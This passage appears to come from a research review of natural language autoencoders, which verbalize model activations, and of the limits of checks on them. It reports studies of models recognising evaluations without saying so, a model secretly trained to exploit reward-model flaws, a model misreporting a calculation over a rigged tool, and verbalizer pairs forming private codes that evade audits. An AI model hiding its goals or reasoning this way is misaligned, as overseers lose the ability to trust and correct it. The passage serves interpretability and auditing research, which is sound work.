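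*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) compared groups of one, two and ten listeners, with untrained listeners replacing existing ones from time to time. Languages were easiest to teach to new listeners when the speaker had a single listener that was repeatedly replaced, followed by two listeners, then ten, and then a listener that was never replaced. In a group of ten, most listeners are already trained on the old language whenever a new listener joins, so training puts less pressure on the speaker to change it.

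The equivalent for an NLA would be to reset the reconstructor periodically to its state just after the warm start. Any convention that had developed since then would stop working, and the verbalizer would do better using words the reconstructor had learned in the warm start. This might slow the growth of private codes, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the warm-start descriptions. Agreement can also reduce performance. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), when agents were made to imitate each other strongly, a measure of shared convention rose from 68 to 87, but their success at the task fell from 99% to 89%.

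None of these methods ensures that words keep their English meanings. If a verbalizer trained with ten reconstructors that all kept learning, all ten could learn that "market" means forest. A new reconstructor's ability to learn the language would not show that the words have their English meanings either. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), new listeners learned a language that other agents had invented and could apply it to cases they had not seen, although the author found no significant pattern in it.

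Developers who train with several reconstructors therefore still need one that they don't use for training or for choosing between versions of the verbalizer. They could sensibly use some reconstructors for training, another for choosing between versions, and a last one for the final audit. The last one should have a different base model and learn from descriptions by a different author. The developers shouldn't see its scores until they have finalized the verbalizer. If they then revise the verbalizer because of those scores, the auditor will need a new reconstructor for the next audit.

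## Does a description that passes say what the model does with the activation?

A description can pass even a perfectly independent check and still be wrong about what the target model does with the activation. The reconstructor only has to identify which activation the description refers to, and it can often do this without information about what the activation is for. This was the central argument of Šekrst and Geld's October 2026 criticism of NLAs.

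### Identifying a state and explaining its role

Their benchmark for a good explanation is an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the answer. This suggested that the model had first worked out "Texas" and then used it to find the capital. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in choosing the answer, replacing it should have made no difference.

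Reconstruction does not include such a test of the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. A reconstructor may need only the list of words to rebuild the right activation. If someone replaced the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only if the new wording moved the rebuilt vector away from the real one.

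Denamganaï found that NLA descriptions identify activations very well, whether or not they are accurate. When he matched each description against 40 candidate activations, the right one came first 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time when one claim in each description was deliberately falsified. There is even less evidence on claims about an activation's role. Šekrst and Geld point out that all the claims deleted in Anthropic's claim-deletion test were about the input text.

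### Would full independence help?

If the second reconstructor shared no conventions with the audited pair (*s* = 0 in the earlier formula), agreement would be strong evidence that the description's words, in their ordinary meaning, identify the activation. But it still couldn't confirm what the description implies about what the model does with the activation.

Suppose two target models are identical up to layer 20 and differ after it. Their layer-20 activations would be the same for any text, so an NLA for that layer would produce the same descriptions for both, and the descriptions would get the same scores from any reconstructor. But the first model's later layers might use "rabbit" to choose a rhyme, while the second model's ignore it. The claim that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would then be true of only the first model, but it would score the same for both. What a model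 does with an activation depends on the layers after it, which developers remove when they build a reconstructor.

As a rough guide, real language models seem to rarely carry information they don't use, because training rewards them for predicting text. If an activation contains "rabbit", the model probably has some use for it, but this reasoning doesn't show what the use is.

The defender could also point out that claims about role sometimes affect the reconstruction. In one of Anthropic's experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description changed the rebuilt vector enough to alter the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the new word only makes the reconstructor produce a vector in a different region of activation space. The researchers still had to steer the model and observe its output to learn how vectors in that region affect it. Šekrst and Geld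 seem right, because the reconstruction score would have been the same if the model had ignored the change.

Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where auditors need them most, because nobody can directly observe whether a production model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested.

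Their main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of it in descriptions from 50 tokens of each transcript. They found them in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work at Anthropic, and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that registered only how artificial a prompt looked would have produced the same results.

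That is a fair objection to calling the state a belief, but auditors may not need to decide whether it is one. If changing the state makes the model behave worse, they have learned something important either way. Researchers can run this test on a production model without knowing in advance whether it has a hidden goal, so the checks are somewhat more available than Šekrst and Geld suggest.

### Did the pressure change the answer?

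Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested whether descriptions convey that pressure in a prompt changed the model's answer. Sood asked the model each question twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option, such as a remark that most people chose option C. The model counted as swayed if its answer changed to that option. Two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, then described the activation at the end of the prompt that included the pressure.

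Sood reports how well simple classifiers could recover three facts from the words of each description. The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Fact to recover, on opinion survey questions | AUC from the description |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model chose | at least 0.98 |
| Which answer the pressure favoured | 0.81–0.92 |
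| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The descriptions barely helped with the causal question. Classifiers using them did about as well as using the model's answer alone. But probes on the same activations reached 0.68 when the pressure came from a person stating an opinion and 0.86 when it came from a reported majority, so the activations contained relevant information that the classifiers could not extract from the descriptions.

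Sood also added a sentence to each of 200 descriptions per NLA, stating either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. The co-trained reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and it did worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. This is what we would expect if Šekrst and Geld's argument is right, but the reconstructor may also have done worse because the added sentences were unlike anything it saw in training.

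Descriptions can sometimes convey a causal fact. On a different set of questions, the same kind of classifier predicted from the descriptions whether the pressure had worked, with an AUC of 0.83–0.92. Sood suspects that this set was easier because it contained only 32 distinct claims with much shared wording. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal that a hint misled the target model, and found that performance on this test improved early in training. But an auditor can't tell from a high reconstruction score whether a description conveys such a fact.

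### Does the description go beyond the input?

An auditor may also learn nothing new from a correct description that only restates the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. They examine two methods older than NLAs. In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a verbalizer that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained on their LatentQA data receives the activations of every input token and answers questions about them. Patchscopes inserts a single token's activation into another prompt and needs no training.

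Earlier work tested these methods on factual questions, such as which currency the United States uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model received the input text and the question but no activations.

| Average accuracy on six kinds of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

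Neither method beat the baseline on average, so success on these questions doesn't require privileged information.

The next experiment tested whether a verbalizer could be recovering the input from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from Llama's layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used every token's activation, Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. With only one token's activation, it averaged 0.26 or 0.31, depending on which model reconstructed the text.

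Patchscopes did somewhat better than that, at 0.38, but it produced an answer from each layer of the verbalizer and was counted as correct if any of them was right. With a single layer, its average fell to about 0.10. These results show that the activations contain enough of the input to make reconstruction a plausible explanation of the LIT and Patchscopes scores, but they don't prove that either method reconstructs the input.

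Li and colleagues then gave the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented people with details such as favourite foods, sports and home countries, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. When the details fitted the cultural background suggested by the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the details were shuffled among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the details were fantasy words, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers.

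They also trained a verbalizer on a larger fantasy set and tried it with two target models, one that had learned the fantasy facts and one that had not.

| Average accuracy on fantasy facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model knows the facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models know the facts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer knows the facts | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the verbalizer scored slightly higher than when both models had learned the facts. It should have scored about zero if its answers came only from what the target model had learned. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since the larger set had at most ten possible values for each detail, and Patchscopes again had many attempts. Even so, whether the target model had learned the facts made no visible difference to the answers.

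NLAs might do better, because training rewards their verbalizers for conveying an activation rather than for answering questions. But the same doubt applies to one of Anthropic's strongest results. Researchers had secretly trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's responses during training. Auditing agents with an NLA identified this motive without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study where the model had learned of the flaws.

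The verbalizer started as a copy of that same model, so it may have described the study from memory instead of from the activations. The activations do seem to have mattered, because an NLA for a later layer still mentioned particular flaws but not the general idea of exploiting reward models. If the verbalizer had relied only on memory, its descriptions should have depended less on the layer. The source of the information may not matter much for the audit as a whole, because the verbalizer's inherited memory is also evidence of what the target model learned, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model was representing at one token.

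### Why another reconstructor can't settle this

Suppose an activation contains "Dallas" but not "Texas", and the verbalizer writes "Dallas, in Texas" because it learned that fact in training. An independent reconstructor will return an activation for Dallas. The word "Texas" won't lower the score and may raise it, since texts about Dallas often mention Texas. The score would be much the same if the target model had inferred "Texas" itself.

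Even a perfect score can't show that a description goes beyond the input. For a given target model, the input text completely determines the activation, so a sufficiently capable reconstructor could rebuild the activation perfectly from an exact copy of the text, even though that copy would not describe what the model had computed from it.

An auditor needs a comparison that separates the possible sources of a description's content. A text-only baseline shows whether another model could have written the same description from the input. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting inputs to which the target model and the verbalizer respond differently. If giving the verbalizer the target's activations changes its answer to match the target's, the verbalizer is probably reading them.

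### Steering with an edited description

An intervention can test a claim about role because it involves the layers that use the activation. In the poem about the carrot, the NLA suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two rebuilt activations:

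Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

They then added this difference to the real activation at the newline, rescaled so that its length was a chosen fraction α of the activation's own length:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

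This is good evidence that the newline activation influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

A further experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a reward rule that favoured even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the rule, and steered the model with the resulting difference, averaged over five descriptions. The edit did not name any number or mention the word "odd". The model gave odd answers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

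Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's latent belief about what the rule rewards. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The state would then influence the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public interface.

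Steering can also expose a private code. In the four-place example, the verbalizer writes "market" for a forest story. If an auditor changes "market" to "harbour", the co-trained reconstructor returns the market activation. Steering with the difference should then move the story to a market, even though the edited description says "harbour". This test works only if the target model uses the setting when it continues the story.

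Šekrst and Geld propose a routine version of the test. The auditor edits a claim about the activation's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim stays marked as unverified. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares its behaviour with what the edited claim predicts. They would also report claims about role separately from claims that only identify the activation, so that readers don't take the score as support for both.

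### Checking claims with a probe

A probe measures the activation independently of any convention between the verbalizer and reconstructor. Dingeto used this method to check descriptions of Pythia-160M's activations. For each content word the verbalizer listed, a newly fitted probe estimated from the activation whether the word had occurred in the recent text.

The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the model trained with RECAP, whose added heads keep chosen content readable, and 0.823 on the control model. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the probe therefore ranks them in the wrong order 3.5% of the time with RECAP and 17.7% of the time without it. When used to flag false claims on the RECAP model, the probe caught 93% of them, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

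When Dingeto chose false words that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible, the probe's AUC was still 0.952 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.508, practically chance, on the control. This protection covered only the 64 words that RECAP had targeted. For the next 64 words, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the control.

A probe can only confirm or reject what the activation clearly contains. In the template world about stories, Dingeto had a probe reject a claim only when it was more than 90% confident in a different answer. On the standard target model, the verbalizer made 733 false claims about details from before the marked position, and the probe rejected only 27. All 27 rejections were correct, but most of the details had faded too much for the probe to read them confidently. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for words in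 a text but very hard for hidden intentions.

Even a correct reading doesn't show that the model uses the content, because content can be easy to read and have almost no effect on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activation holding the content that RECAP had made readable, the model's behaviour barely changed (an effect of about 0.003). RECAP's heads reward the model for keeping this content whether or not it helps with prediction, so a model trained in the ordinary way may hold less unused information.

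### Attribution graphs and recurring claims

An attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check an explanation of why Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that stored answer.

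The graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. The model's answer drew on both the stored result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the stored result. This evidence about the causal role comes from features that a different method had found, but it still depends on how well those features represent the model's real computation. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about the Dallas graph, which came from a more readable substitute for part of the network. They add that such graphs take a lot of human effort for each prompt.

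The tool example also shows that the token at which a claim appears can matter. Because the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and not earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. To study this, the researchers relied on recurring claims, which are more often true. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and mentioned other foreign languages much less often. In one case, the descriptions mentioned "Russian" before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

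The pattern led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. These examples are much better evidence than the pattern alone, because a model may represent a recurring theme without acting on it.

### Which errors each check can detect

| Check | Private code | Unsupported detail | Restated input | Wrong causal role |
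|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained reconstruction score | No | No | No | No |
| Swap to an independent reconstructor | Yes, unless it shares the code | Rarely | No | No |
| Comparison with the input text | Partly: finds false words, but not whether the pair relies on them | Yes, for claims about the text | Partly: finds quotations | No |
| Text-only baseline | No | No | Yes | No |
| Probe on the activation | Partly: finds false words, but not whether the pair relies on them | Yes, if the content is readable and labelled examples exist | No | No |
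| Recurrence across tokens | No | Partly: recurring claims are more often true | No | No |
| Attribution graph | No | Partly: a matching feature supports the claim | Partly: can reveal a result that the input doesn't state | Yes, if its features represent the computation well |
| Steering with an edited description | Yes, if the model uses the content | Partly: only for details that affect the output | No | Partly: shows an effect on the output, but not whether the state is a belief |
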